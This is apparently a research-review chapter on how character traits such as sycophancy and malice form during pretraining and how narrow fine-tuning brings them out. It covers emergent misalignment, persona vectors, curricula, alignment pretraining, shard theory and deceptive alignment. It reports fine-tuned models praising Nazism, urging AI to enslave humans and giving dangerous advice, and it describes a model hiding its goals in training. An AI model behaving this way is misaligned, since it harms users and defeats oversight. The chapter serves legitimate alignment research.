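Sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, is one of the few candidate goals that researchers have traced through pretraining. They treat it as a character trait, like malice or humour, and look for its persona direction in a model's internal activity. Other experiments show that fine-tuning on a narrow task can bring out a broad trait. Traits are therefore the closest thing to values for which there is evidence both about when they form and that fine-tuning can later adopt them, although the evidence comes from separate experiments.

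### Extracting a trait and testing it

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, adapted a method that other researchers had developed for chat models. A model straight from pretraining continues a text instead of following instructions, so they gave it a description of a character called Alex and the beginning of a situation. In one description, Alex compulsively tries to please people and drops any opinion they disagree with. In the opposite one, he prides himself on intellectual honesty. In one situation, a friend wants to know whether a new business idea is as brilliant as the friend believes.

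For each trait, the model continued 20 such situations under five versions of the description. Another model scored each continuation from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers kept only those that passed on both. The persona direction *v* is the difference in one layer's average activity between the two sets of continuations.

To test the direction, they added it to the layer's activity *h* while the model wrote about new situations:

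*h* → *h* + *c*μ*v*/‖*v*‖

Here ‖*v*‖ is the length of *v*, μ is the typical length of the activity in that layer, and *c* sets the strength of the push. With *c* = 0.2, the length of the push is a fifth of μ. If the trait score rises, the direction affects what the model writes.

### Four traits in two models

The researchers ran this test on 17 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 for four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. The first working directions appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining. The effect of the evil direction had levelled off by about 12 billion of the nearly 6 trillion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end.

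Some traits form before others. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that common and simple traits form first, which fits the theory of learning order. They describe evil as ubiquitous online, and humour as requiring skills that the model is still acquiring. They leave it to later work to determine which parts of the pretraining data form each trait.

The directions may also exist before the method can find them. At the earliest checkpoints the model could not write coherent text in character, so the researchers had nothing to average. The late arrival of humour also doesn't hold for both models. In Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with different training data, the humorous direction was easier to steer with, even though the model was rarely funny on request until the last checkpoints. The earliest public Apertus checkpoint, taken 1.4 per cent of the way through training (after 210 billion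 tokens), already contained working directions, but it is too late to confirm the figure of 0.22 per cent.

The directions kept changing after they formed. In OLMo-3, the earliest ones had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with their final versions. Two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions have a cosine near zero, so the resemblance is real, but the early and final directions are still about 73 degrees apart. The content of the traits also shifted, with more of the evil continuations involving cruelty for pleasure as pretraining went on.

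Adding an early direction to the activity of the finished chat model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, still strengthened the trait, and directions from later checkpoints had a larger effect. Partial overlap with the final direction could explain both results. If an early direction has a cosine of 0.3 with the final one, a push along the early direction moves the activity 0.3 times as far along the final one. In Apertus, however, evil directions from the first 13 trillion of 15 trillion training tokens had almost no effect on the chat version.

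These directions also have fairly weak effects. At the end of OLMo-3's pretraining, the evil direction raised the average evil score by about 13 points out of 100. Extracting evil from dialogues or stories instead of descriptions produced directions with cosine similarities below 0.5 to one another, and all of them worked. A model evidently has several overlapping representations of malice rather than a single one.

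Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training adjusts traits from pretraining and that preference training (DPO) does most to suppress evil and sycophancy. However, they measure the trait score with steering minus the score without it, and this difference can shrink either because the model resists steering or because it already shows more of the trait without steering. Olmo 3's sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO, so a smaller steering effect does not show that DPO made the model more honest.

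### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known case of fine-tuning that brings out a trait. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. The model then wrote insecure code for more than 80 per cent of new programming requests, as one would expect. But it also praised Nazi ideology, wrote that AI should enslave humans, and advised a bored user to look for expired medicines to take.

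Researchers call this emergent misalignment. On eight questions unrelated to code, 20 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1. These rates depend on the choice of questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that the original experiments found a rate of 6 per cent on a wider set of 48 questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that rates also shift substantially when different judges or thresholds score identical answers.

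The training data here are ambiguous in the sense defined earlier, because they fit both the rule "put security flaws in code" and the rule "harm the user". These rules predict different answers to a question about boredom. Two control experiments support this reading. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce similar misbehaviour, nor did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for a lesson on security. Supplying flaws the user wants is not a sign of malice, so the data in the second control do not fit the rule "harm the user".

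This misbehaviour comes closer to a value than most of the preferences in earlier chapters, because it appears in many settings that the fine-tuning did not cover. But the fine-tuned GPT-4o answered most questions acceptably, so it did not consistently favour harm. Betley and colleagues describe the misbehaviour as diffuse and not directed at a goal.

### Traits that fine-tuning strengthens

Betley and colleagues also review work on the cause of this misalignment, including a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues at OpenAI. Wang's team used a sparse autoencoder, which represents a model's activity as a sum of features from a learned dictionary, much as a crosscoder does for several checkpoints. They found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on tasks such as writing insecure code strengthened a "toxic persona" feature, which then became active on requests unrelated to the training. Misalignment became more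 common when they directly strengthened this feature and less common when they weakened it.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for such features in four open models with 7 to 27 billion weights. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice made 17 to 35 per cent of the models' answers misaligned, against less than 1 per cent after good advice in the same fields. In the models fine-tuned on good advice, the researchers then strengthened 126 candidate features one at a time, and 25 of them caused coherent misaligned answers. One feature, in Google's Gemma 3, raised the rate to 62 per cent, well above the rates after harmful fine-tuning.

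So these models already contained features that could produce broad misbehaviour. But the amount by which harmful fine-tuning strengthened a feature did not predict how much misbehaviour that feature could cause, so the features that change most during fine-tuning are not necessarily the ones responsible for the misbehaviour.

To study where the features came from, Vetter and colleagues ran a million web documents through the models. The documents that activated the features most included stories about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces. Fine-tuning on such documents, lightly edited into answers to questions, did not reliably cause broad misalignment. The highest rate of misalignment was 4.6 per cent, in a model that gave incoherent answers about a third of the time.

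The results changed when a language model wrote new questions and answers based on the same documents. Fine-tuning Gemma 3 on these produced a rate of 10.4 per cent with less than 10 per cent incoherence, compared with 4.0 per cent for questions and answers based on random documents. Vetter and colleagues suggest, as one possible interpretation, that fine-tuning binds a character from pretraining to the role of the assistant. This is very close to the assumption that later training attaches goals to existing concepts. Their evidence for it is indirect, because the documents came from an open collection rather than the models' own undisclosed data, and a document that activates a feature may not have helped to form it.

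Nadaf tested whether broad misalignment requires an existing trait. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same answers after each of two introductions, one presenting the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful. The differences in the model's activity gave four directions for each of four unrelated subjects. The sets of directions overlapped by 51 per cent on average, compared with less than 0.1 per cent for random sets.

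Nadaf then removed the shared directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5 per cent. Adding the shared directions to the original model, without any fine-tuning, raised the share to as much as 45.4 per cent.

This is strong evidence that the directions matter, but the model also stopped giving bad advice on the subject of its fine-tuning. Nadaf may have removed the model's ability to represent a bad character at all, which would prevent it from learning the narrow behavior as well as the broad one. The directions also came from a post-trained model, so they may not have formed during pretraining.

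Transplants between models are better evidence of an origin in pretraining. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, took a misalignment direction from one version of Qwen2.5-32B and added it to another that shared only its pretraining. The recipient gave misaligned answers 2.8 per cent of the time, compared with about 1.1 per cent with random directions. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) trained a base model on harmful advice and added the resulting weight change to its finished chat version. The chat version became broadly misaligned too, most clearly when the change was multiplied by 2.5 to 3. Betley and colleagues also observed emergent misalignment in a base model, so the effect does not depend on anything post-training adds.

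### Why the broad rule often wins

Soligo, Turner and colleagues investigated why models fine-tuned to give bad medical advice usually become misaligned more broadly, when they could learn to give bad medical advice and otherwise behave well. According to the summary of their work in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), models fine-tuned on different harmful data converge towards a shared representation of general misalignment. Soligo's team argued that this broad solution has a lower training error than the narrow one, is more stable, and has more influence on the model's predictions for text like that used in pretraining.

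The theory of fine-tuning suggests why training on narrow data can produce a broad trait. To learn the rule "give harmful answers", the model can use a trait it already represents, whereas "give harmful answers about medicine only" requires combining that trait with a subject. If gradient descent strengthens established features fastest, the model should learn the broad rule more quickly.

Developers can offset that advantage by penalising changes to the model's answers on other subjects:

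total cost = error on the bad advice + λ × (change in answers on other subjects)

The usual measure of change is the KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability and grows as the probabilities diverge. Suppose the broad solution has an error of 1.00 and a change of 0.50, and the narrow one has an error of 1.05 and a change of 0.01. The narrow solution then has the lower total of error plus λ times change once λ exceeds 0.05/0.49, or about 0.10. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) cites evidence that a KL penalty can produce narrow misalignment without general misalignment. So models can learn the narrow rule but tend not to without an added penalty.

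*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) searched for narrow solutions by varying the learning schedule instead. It found no strong runs that behaved better on other subjects at a similar or lower training error. This supports the argument of Soligo's team, although a different search might have succeeded.

Drake and Eberstadt found an important exception. Many fine-tuning experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a change to each weight matrix. The rank limits how complex this change can be. For a matrix with 5,000 rows and columns, a change of rank 32 has 320,000 adjustable numbers instead of 25 million. When Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on insecure code with LoRA, 3.4 per cent of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 0.3 per cent when they trained all the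 weights on the same data. Within LoRA, broad misalignment also fell as the rank increased.

| Rank of the weight change | Misaligned answers | Insecure code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10.4% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 5.4% |

Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a restricted update uses an existing malicious trait because it cannot build a dedicated mechanism for writing insecure code. A less restricted update can build that mechanism and doesn't need the trait. If so, how strongly fine-tuning favors existing traits depends on how much freedom it has to create something new, much as the theoretical models predicted.

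However, the table comes from one training run per rank, and smaller Qwen models showed no such pattern. Unrestricted updates also do not always produce a narrow result. Training all the weights on bad medical advice still made about 22 per cent of answers misaligned. In Drake and Eberstadt's account, this differs from the result for insecure code because openly harmful advice lies closer to the malicious trait, so the trait remains useful even when the update is unrestricted.

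Experiments also disagree about when models learn the broad rule. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and 12 open models mastered the target task before they became broadly misaligned, so stopping early could avoid the problem. Betley and colleagues also saw the two develop at different times, but doubted that stopping early would be enough. If the narrow skill does come first, a broad trait is not simply the easiest thing to learn, and may instead reduce the error further once the model can do the task.

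### Which trait fine-tuning adopts

Much of this evidence supports the third claim, that fine-tuning on ambiguous data favours features that are already accessible, but it gives much less support to the idea that early features have an advantage over late ones. The evil direction is the difference between a malicious Alex and a benevolent one, so extracting it requires a model that can portray both. This means the method always gives malice and benevolence the same emergence time.

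The sycophantic direction separates a version of Alex who flatters his friend's business idea from one who gives an honest opinion. Here too, the direction's emergence time indicates when a model can represent the contrast, but not which version a reward will strengthen.

The fine-tuning data have a much clearer influence. In Vetter and colleagues' experiments, good and bad advice in the same fields moved the same models in opposite directions. *Emergent Misalignment*, a study of Qwen2.5-7B at every checkpoint of fine-tuning, found that flawed medical data led first to made-up facts and then, about 18 to 22 checkpoints later, to malicious traits. Flawed mathematical data led to made-up facts but no malice. *Concept Influence* (2026) describes earlier work that used persona directions to identify fine-tuning data that would bring out a given trait. A developer with the data and the finished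 model can therefore make some forecasts without knowing when the trait formed.

How far a trait spreads also depends on the data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far 822 prompts from real users were from the fine-tuning prompts in the model's activations before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the model gave more malicious answers to the closer prompts. Across 12 combinations of models and data, the average rank correlation between distance and malice was −0.73. The researchers averaged the scores of prompts at similar distances, which makes the pattern look tidier than it would for single prompts.

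The form of the data mattered as well as its content. Harmful material written as code caused about half as much misalignment as the same material written as advice. In Olmo 3.1, the misalignment directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, compared with −0.04 for those from medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice increased its misalignment.

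Li and colleagues therefore reject the idea that these models switch to an evil persona. When they instead prompted a model to be evil, its malice did not depend on how far a question was from any training data. This is good evidence against a single general trait that every harmful dataset activates. There could still be several partly shared traits, and the result still suggests that a model's state before fine-tuning helps determine the outcome. Zhang and colleagues similarly predicted how well aligned a model's answers would be after harmful fine-tuning from its activity beforehand, including activity in the pretrained model. Neither group used emergence times to make its predictions.

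To test whether knowing when traits form helps predict which ones fine-tuning adopts, a researcher could use traits that form at different stages and can appear separately. In OLMo-3, malice forms early and humour late. The researcher could fine-tune the model on answers that are both cruel and funny, then test it with questions that allow either a kind joke or a humourless insult. Even if the model answered with insults, the researcher would still need to rule out that cruelty was easier to extract when pretraining ended.

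### Narrow fine-tuning and ordinary post-training

Ordinary post-training covers many subjects and many kinds of answer, whereas these experiments repeat one kind of bad answer thousands of times. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) presents evidence that this narrowness matters. Researchers ran models on random web text before and after narrow fine-tuning and compared their activations on the first few tokens. The differences were enough to reveal the subject of the fine-tuning. When the researchers added these differences to the activations of a model trained on risky financial advice and asked it for a joke, it wrote about high-growth stocks.

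The researchers suspect that the models overfitted to a single theme. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the traces, though in some cases the models learned the intended lesson less well. They warn that narrowly fine-tuned models may be poor stand-ins for models with broader training, such as chat training. Even small details of narrow data can matter. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to reverse misalignment almost at once, but that differences in answer length largely explained the effect.

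Varied data may also prevent a broad trait from taking hold. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) compared five defences, including a KL penalty. The best was to mix in general chat examples, selected because an aligned and a misaligned model predicted them very differently. These examples work like the counterexamples in the earlier experiments, because they fit the narrow rule but contradict the broad one. Ordinary post-training includes many such examples, so an existing malicious trait is probably less likely to take hold there than in these experiments.

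That protection weakens if training rewards bad behaviour across many tasks. Vetter and colleagues cite experiments in which reinforcement learning produced emergent misalignment, in some cases from badly specified rewards and in others from rewards that looked harmless.

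## Experiments that change what pretraining teaches, or when

Researchers have seen malice form early in pretraining and humour form late, but to change when either trait forms, they would have to retrain the model from the beginning. One such run takes about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours for a model with 6.9 billion weights, according to *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026). The best-controlled experiments therefore use tiny networks, and those with larger models often rely on a single run per condition.

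These experiments change the content of the training data, its timing, or both. If a model turns out differently when only the timing changes, the order of training had an effect. Changing the content can show that what a model learned before fine-tuning influences what it does afterwards, but not that learning something early matters more than learning it late.

### Learning two tasks apart

In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) taught two-layer transformers to copy either the first or the last symbol of a short string. Each input contained four solved examples and one new string. If the examples pair each string with its first symbol, such as "plome" with "p", the answer for "tarik" is "t". If they pair each string with its last symbol, the answer is "k".

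One schedule began with 90 per cent of inputs requiring the last symbol and gradually moved to an even mixture. The other used an even mixture throughout. All 100 networks on the gradual schedule learned to solve new inputs, compared with 22 of 100 on the constant one. The other 78 memorised answers to the 20,000 training sequences but mostly guessed between the first and last symbols on new inputs. When every pass through the data used fresh sequences, 19 of 20 networks succeeded on the gradual schedule and none of 20 on the constant one.

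The researchers then trained the successful networks to refuse one of the two tasks. Networks from the gradual schedule rarely refused the other task by mistake, while those from the constant schedule often did so early in fine-tuning.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the output of the second attention layer with its average. In networks trained on the gradual schedule, accuracy at copying the first symbol fell to 2 per cent, but accuracy at copying the last stayed at 99 per cent. In networks trained on the constant schedule, the figures were 52 and 43 per cent, roughly what a network would score by guessing which task applied. The gradual schedule had produced largely separate circuits for the two tasks, while networks trained on the constant schedule used one circuit for both. Refusal training mostly modified the parts each network already used for the task. This is good evidence,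 though on a very small scale, that fine-tuning builds on the circuits formed in pretraining.

Learning the tasks at different times helped, regardless of which came first. When the gradual schedule started with the first symbol instead of the last, all 30 networks succeeded and refusals again spilled over very little. If this carried over to language models, emergence times might predict which behaviours a developer can suppress separately, but not which behaviour a reward would favour.

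The gradual schedule also changed the training content slightly. The published settings imply that about a third of all its inputs called for the first symbol, compared with half under the constant schedule. Because the networks learned the more common task first, a constant mixture of 15 to 85 also worked in all five networks tested, though more slowly. Unequal frequencies can therefore separate two tasks without a deliberate schedule. Skills also appear at unequal frequencies in ordinary text, so normal pretraining may already separate many of them.

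The link between separate circuits and selective refusal may also weaken in deeper networks. Across all the settings Bruijns and colleagues tried, the correlation between specialisation and mistaken refusals was −0.70 in two-layer networks but only −0.21 in four-layer ones.

### Rules first or violations first

In their second experiment, the direction of the schedule did matter. Four-layer transformers learned an artificial language of short personal profiles, governed by five rules such as "anyone named Alice is a builder". The researchers called a sentence misaligned if it broke a rule. During pretraining, the share of misaligned sentences either rose from 5 to 80 per cent or stayed at 40, with the same total exposure to them. The researchers then fine-tuned all the networks in the same way on sentences that broke no rules.

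When the fine-tuned networks generated text freely, they almost never broke a rule, whichever schedule they had been trained on. The researchers also gave them openings that triggered a single rule, such as a profile of someone named Alice that stopped just before her job, and measured the probability of a wrong completion. This probability was significantly lower after the rising schedule, a difference that did not appear in the freely generated text.

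Three further schedules help to explain the result.

| Misaligned share during pretraining | Overall share | Wrong completions after fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% throughout | 5% | Low |
| Rising from 5% to 80% | 40% | About as low |
| 40% throughout | 40% | Higher |
| Falling from 80% to 5% | 40% | About as high as with 80% throughout |
| 80% throughout | 80% | High |

The rising and falling schedules contain the same mixture in opposite orders. Networks on the falling schedule followed the rules better than those on the rising schedule at the end of pretraining, as expected from the sentences they had seen most recently, but worse after identical fine-tuning. This is the clearest evidence of path dependence in any of these experiments, and it suggests that early learning influences the fine-tuned network more than late learning does.

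A possible cause is that the first attention layer settles before the others. Networks trained on the rising schedule relied more on that layer to connect a name with the job it required. Blocking this connection in the first layer increased rule-breaking more in these networks than in those trained on the constant schedule.

The result also bears on the claim that fine-tuning favours accessible features. A network could learn the fine-tuning sentences either by using the rules or by memorising the sentences. Networks that were trained on the rules before most of the violations seem to have relied more on the rules. Bruijns and colleagues found the same advantage with up to 40 rules and larger datasets, so it does not depend on the original five rules.

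The data conflict in only one of the two experiments. Copying the first symbol of one string doesn't contradict copying the last symbol of another, but every sentence about an Alice who is a doctor is evidence against the rule. Order may matter most when later data contradict earlier data. But these networks went through a small set of sentences 800 times before fine-tuning, while large language models see most of their text far less often and have concepts much less tidy than a rule about Alice.

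### Changing what a model reads about AI

Tice and colleagues changed the content of pretraining in much larger models to test whether training on text about misbehaving AI systems makes a model more likely to misbehave when it takes the role of an AI assistant. All their models had 6.9 billion weights and trained on about 550 billion tokens. One trained on ordinary text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, the researchers added artificial articles, stories and lectures, which made up about 1 per cent of the data. These described AI systems that behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

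They tested the models on 4,174 situations with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own goals. Some of the situations came from articles, and the added documents described similar ones. The rest came from textbooks, and none of the added documents matched them. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

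| Pretraining data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 40 to 6 per cent on the textbook questions is better evidence than the fall on the article questions, because the model had not read thousands of documents about nearly the same situations as those in the textbook questions. The bad examples did not change the results on the textbook questions.

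All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model whose pretraining included text about well-behaved AI. Pretraining data can evidently influence a model's choices after post-training.

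However, the model pretrained on text about badly behaved AI ended up less misaligned than the one pretrained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that this pretraining may have made bad behaviour easier for post-training to target. If so, a more accessible concept can be easier to suppress as well as easier to adopt, and the content of fine-tuning determines which happens.

The researchers also varied when they added the documents. Before post-training, documents added near the end of training had the largest effect. After post-training, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI throughout made misaligned choices 13.2 per cent of the time, compared with 15.2 per cent for a model trained on them only in the last 1 per cent of training. The first model was trained on about 11 times as many tokens of these documents, so this comparison does not isolate timing. But if early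 exposure itself had a large advantage, the gap should have been wider. With one run per model, the two-point difference could also be chance.

Documents about good behaviour did not protect the models against emergent misalignment from narrow fine-tuning. They also had much less effect in a pipeline closer to commercial practice. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes testing the same documents on a model about the size of the company's o4-mini reasoning model. After pretraining, OpenAI trained one copy on documents about well-behaved AI, another on documents about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. All three then learned to reason through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, without any safety training.

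On questions like those of Tice and colleagues, the copies still differed in the expected direction, but by less. In more realistic conversations, the copy trained on documents about good behaviour and the copy trained on documents about bad behaviour scored about the same, and both scored higher than the copy trained on neither. When the copies acted as agents, their average scores were indistinguishable. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have helped by making alignment a more salient topic. The copies were trained on the documents after ordinary pretraining, so this test can't rule out a more lasting effect from introducing them earlier.

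### A new motive and an ambiguous task

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) used fine-tuning data designed to leave the choice between two motives open, which neither of the previous tests did. In the paper's invented job, a model assigns crews to trading voyages. It can follow a charter that shares work fairly among qualified crews, or it can choose the cheapest crew. Before fine-tuning, the researchers trained models on documents describing dispatchers who followed one of these motives. In the fine-tuning examples, both motives led to the same assignment, much as truth and approval coincide in the chatbot's scored answers.

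They then tested GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion weights, on cases where the motives conflicted. The version trained on documents about the charter followed it 90 per cent of the time, and the version trained on documents about profit chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time. Both versions were fine-tuned on the same examples, so the earlier documents determined which motive the model adopted. This strongly supports the idea behind the third claim, that when fine-tuning data are ambiguous, the outcome depends on the model's state before fine-tuning.

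It is also evidence against using learning order alone to predict that outcome. GLM-4.5-Air had almost certainly learned about profit long before it was trained on documents about a fictional charter, yet it adopted the charter. The documents connected the charter with the job that fine-tuning then taught, and this connection evidently mattered more than which concept the model learned first. Baines and colleagues did not measure how extractable either motive was, so we can't tell whether the documents worked by making the charter more extractable.

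The researchers overturned the preference by replacing only 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples, or 2 per cent, with cases that favoured the other motive. The charter version then followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, and the profit version chose the cheapest crew 46 per cent of the time. In conversation, the charter version still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a model's choices can change while its stated values stay the same.

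The effect was also much weaker under reinforcement learning, the kind of training that matters most to arguments about reward. In a version of Google's Gemma 4, reading about the charter raised the share of charter choices by 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. After this reinforcement learning, the model usually chose the cheapest crew, even though the rewarded tasks were as ambiguous as the supervised examples. When it could reason in writing first, it often considered the charter's rules, and sometimes quoted them, before choosing the cheapest crew anyway.

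These experiments mostly used one run per condition and a single artificial task. Model size also mattered, since the documents had no effect on a model with 4 billion parameters at any amount tested. Results from small models may therefore underestimate how much larger ones can learn from such documents.

### Moving later data into pretraining

If a model learns a feature only after pretraining, later fine-tuning may erase it. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) studied whether mixing some of the post-training data into pretraining prevents this. Their theory uses a two-layer linear network, which learns features in order of their singular values and stops before learning them all.

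Some features in this model have the same strength in every dataset, and the network learns these first. Contested features have strength *s*₀ in the general pretraining data and a larger strength *s*₁ in the post-training data. Specialised features have strength β in the post-training data and do not occur anywhere else. If post-training data make up a share α of pretraining, the network learns the specialised features before the contested ones when

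αβ > (1 − α)*s*₀ + α*s*₁

If *s*₀ is 0.2, *s*₁ is 0.5 and β is 3, the condition holds once α exceeds about 7.4 per cent. Without any mixing, the specialised features have no strength in pretraining, so the network never learns them. In this model a feature that starts at zero stays at zero, so post-training has to change the contested features instead, and later fine-tuning changes them again. If the network has learned the specialised features, post-training can use those, and fine-tuning on unrelated data does not change them.

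The published assumptions conflict. The condition above requires β > *s*₁, but the section on forgetting assumes β < (*s*₁ − *s*₀)/2, and no positive strengths satisfy both. The conclusion about forgetting appears to hold without the second assumption, provided training brings the features close enough to their targets. The sharp threshold is specific to linear networks, since Boursier and Flammarion showed that fine-tuning can build a missing feature in a ReLU network.

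The experiments are more convincing. Feng and colleagues trained models with 135 million weights on web text, then music text, then chemistry text. In the cleanest comparison, every model saw the same amount of music text exactly once, but the researchers varied how much of it came during pretraining. Models that saw more of it early were worse at predicting music text immediately after post-training, but better after they had also trained on chemistry. Timing therefore affected how well the learning lasted.

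In another comparison, the researchers continued post-training on music until the models stopped improving. Early exposure then made almost no difference to immediate performance, but models with more early exposure still forgot less. As with the artificial language, an ordinary test would not have shown this effect.

The benefit also appeared in most experiments on models with a billion weights. The exception was FLAN, a dataset of instructions and answers, where early exposure did not noticeably improve the trade-off between remembering the instructions and learning the next task. The benefit did appear with a newer instruction dataset. None of these experiments used preference training or reinforcement learning as the final stage.

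Feng and colleagues also looked for the pattern in OLMo-2-7B, without changing its pretraining. They fine-tuned its instruction-trained version on chemistry and measured how much worse it became at predicting 50,000 example answers from its earlier training. It forgot less about familiar answers, meaning those the original pretrained model already predicted well. Among answers that the instruction-trained model predicted equally well, it forgot the familiar ones about a quarter as much as the unfamiliar ones. This is evidence that a model's state at the end of pretraining affects how long later learning lasts, but they did not measure when the answers had become familiar.

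Durability matters for values because a chatbot that stopped valuing truth after further training would be of little use to its developer. But forgetting less about music is different from preferring one of two rules that fit the same reward. The theory doesn't rank two features that pretraining has already taught, and pretraining has probably taught both truth and approval.

### When to start safety training

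*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) varied when safety data entered pretraining and measured the models' internal features and behaviour. The models had 1.7 billion weights and trained on 600 billion tokens. The safety data consisted of harmful texts rewritten with explanations of the danger, and examples of refusals. The models began training on it at the start of pretraining, after 20 per cent of pretraining or after 60 per cent. Until then, they trained only on ordinary text that a filter had classified as safe.

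An earlier start also meant more safety data in total, so the experiment changed both timing and content. With ordinary text generation, models whose safety data started at 20 or 60 per cent produced the fewest harmful answers, both before and after instruction training. If only the amount of data mattered, the earliest start should have given the safest model. After further fine-tuning on mathematics, a start at about 20 per cent worked best.

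In some versions, Sam and colleagues inserted a special marker into harmful training texts. They could then use a different method of generating text, discarding continuations after which the model predicted that marker. This method worked best in models that had learned the marker from the beginning.

A linear classifier also separated safe from harmful text most accurately in the models with the earliest start, particularly when the training data contained the marker. This fits the second claim, that early features end up easier to extract, although the larger amount of safety data could explain it too. But the models with the clearest internal distinction were not the safest in ordinary use, so making a feature easier to extract did not ensure that the model acted on it. The distinction helped most when the text-generation method used it directly.

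## Arguments about AI goals that rest on learning order

Four arguments about the goals of AI systems use learning order as a premise. They appeared mostly between 2020 and 2023, before most of the experiments relevant to them.

### Shard theory

Alex Turner, Quintin Pope and others developed shard theory to explain how reward shapes values in people and artificial agents. In their account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded act, rather than giving the agent the goal of getting more reward.

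The standard example in shard theory is a baby who happens to get a lollipop into its mouth. The sugar triggers a hard-wired reward, which strengthens whatever the brain was computing just beforehand, including its response to the lollipop as a bright red disc in the middle of the visual field. The next time a red disc appears, the baby is more likely to reach for it. A shard is a computation like this, which becomes active in certain contexts and steers behaviour. The reward circuit cannot isolate the computation that led to the reward, so it strengthens many recent ones at once, and the child grows up with a mixture of overlapping desires.

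A shard can respond only to something the network represents. This is where learning order comes in, because a concept that a network has not yet learned cannot become the object of a value. The argument has three premises:

1. Reward strengthens the computations that produced the rewarded behaviour.
2. Those computations use features that the network already has.
3. Once strengthened, they go on steering behaviour in new situations.

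The idea that reward strengthens what came before it nearly describes the algorithm, as Abdulsalam and colleagues' analysis showed. The CoinRun agents also fit the theory, since they kept running past the spot to which their own critic assigned the highest value.

The premise about existing features holds only as a tendency, since Abdulsalam and colleagues' transformer developed shortcuts that its pretraining data did not contain. The evidence for persistence is mixed. The goals that Brown and Young's maze agents learned first survived a second stage of reward, but Olmo 3's safety-related values rose in one stage of fine-tuning and fell in the next.

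Even if all three premises are true, they don't imply that early concepts have an advantage over late ones in a language model. The baby acquires concepts and values together, so an early concept can be reinforced by years of reward before a later one forms. A language model reads trillions of tokens before it receives any reward. If it has learned about both truth and approval by then, shard theory predicts that both will gain some strength, because both go with high scores, but not how strong each will be relative to the other.

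This is an example of a more general criticism, that shard theory makes few formal predictions. For trained agents, "shard" can look like a name for any set of computations that reward has strengthened, and it is hard to say what result would count against the theory. Turner has acknowledged that calling it a theory may have been a mistake. Brown and Young's equations come close to formalizing it for one narrow case. In their mazes, the order of the rewards explained very little of the agents' choices.

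### Understanding the goal before having one

Deceptive alignment is a situation in which a model has a goal its developers did not intend, understands that it is in training, and behaves well so that training will leave its goal alone. Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, argues that this is very unlikely in transformative AI (systems powerful enough to change society profoundly) if developers train it much as they train current chatbots. The argument depends on the order in which a model acquires four properties:

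- **Goal-directedness.** The model consistently pursues something in the outside world.
- **Long-term goals.** It cares about results beyond the current episode, the single task or conversation for which it receives feedback.
- **Understanding of the intended goal.** It knows what its developers want well enough to imitate a model that shares their aim.
- **Situational awareness.** It knows that it is a model in training and that its behaviour affects how training will change it.

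The learning order is dangerous if a model acquires a goal of its own before it learns what the intended goal is. Wheaton thinks current methods produce the opposite order. Pretraining teaches a model what it means to follow instructions and respect ethical limits, without giving it long-term goals. When fine-tuning then makes the model more goal-directed, gradient descent can turn the concept it has already learned into its goal, without building a substitute.

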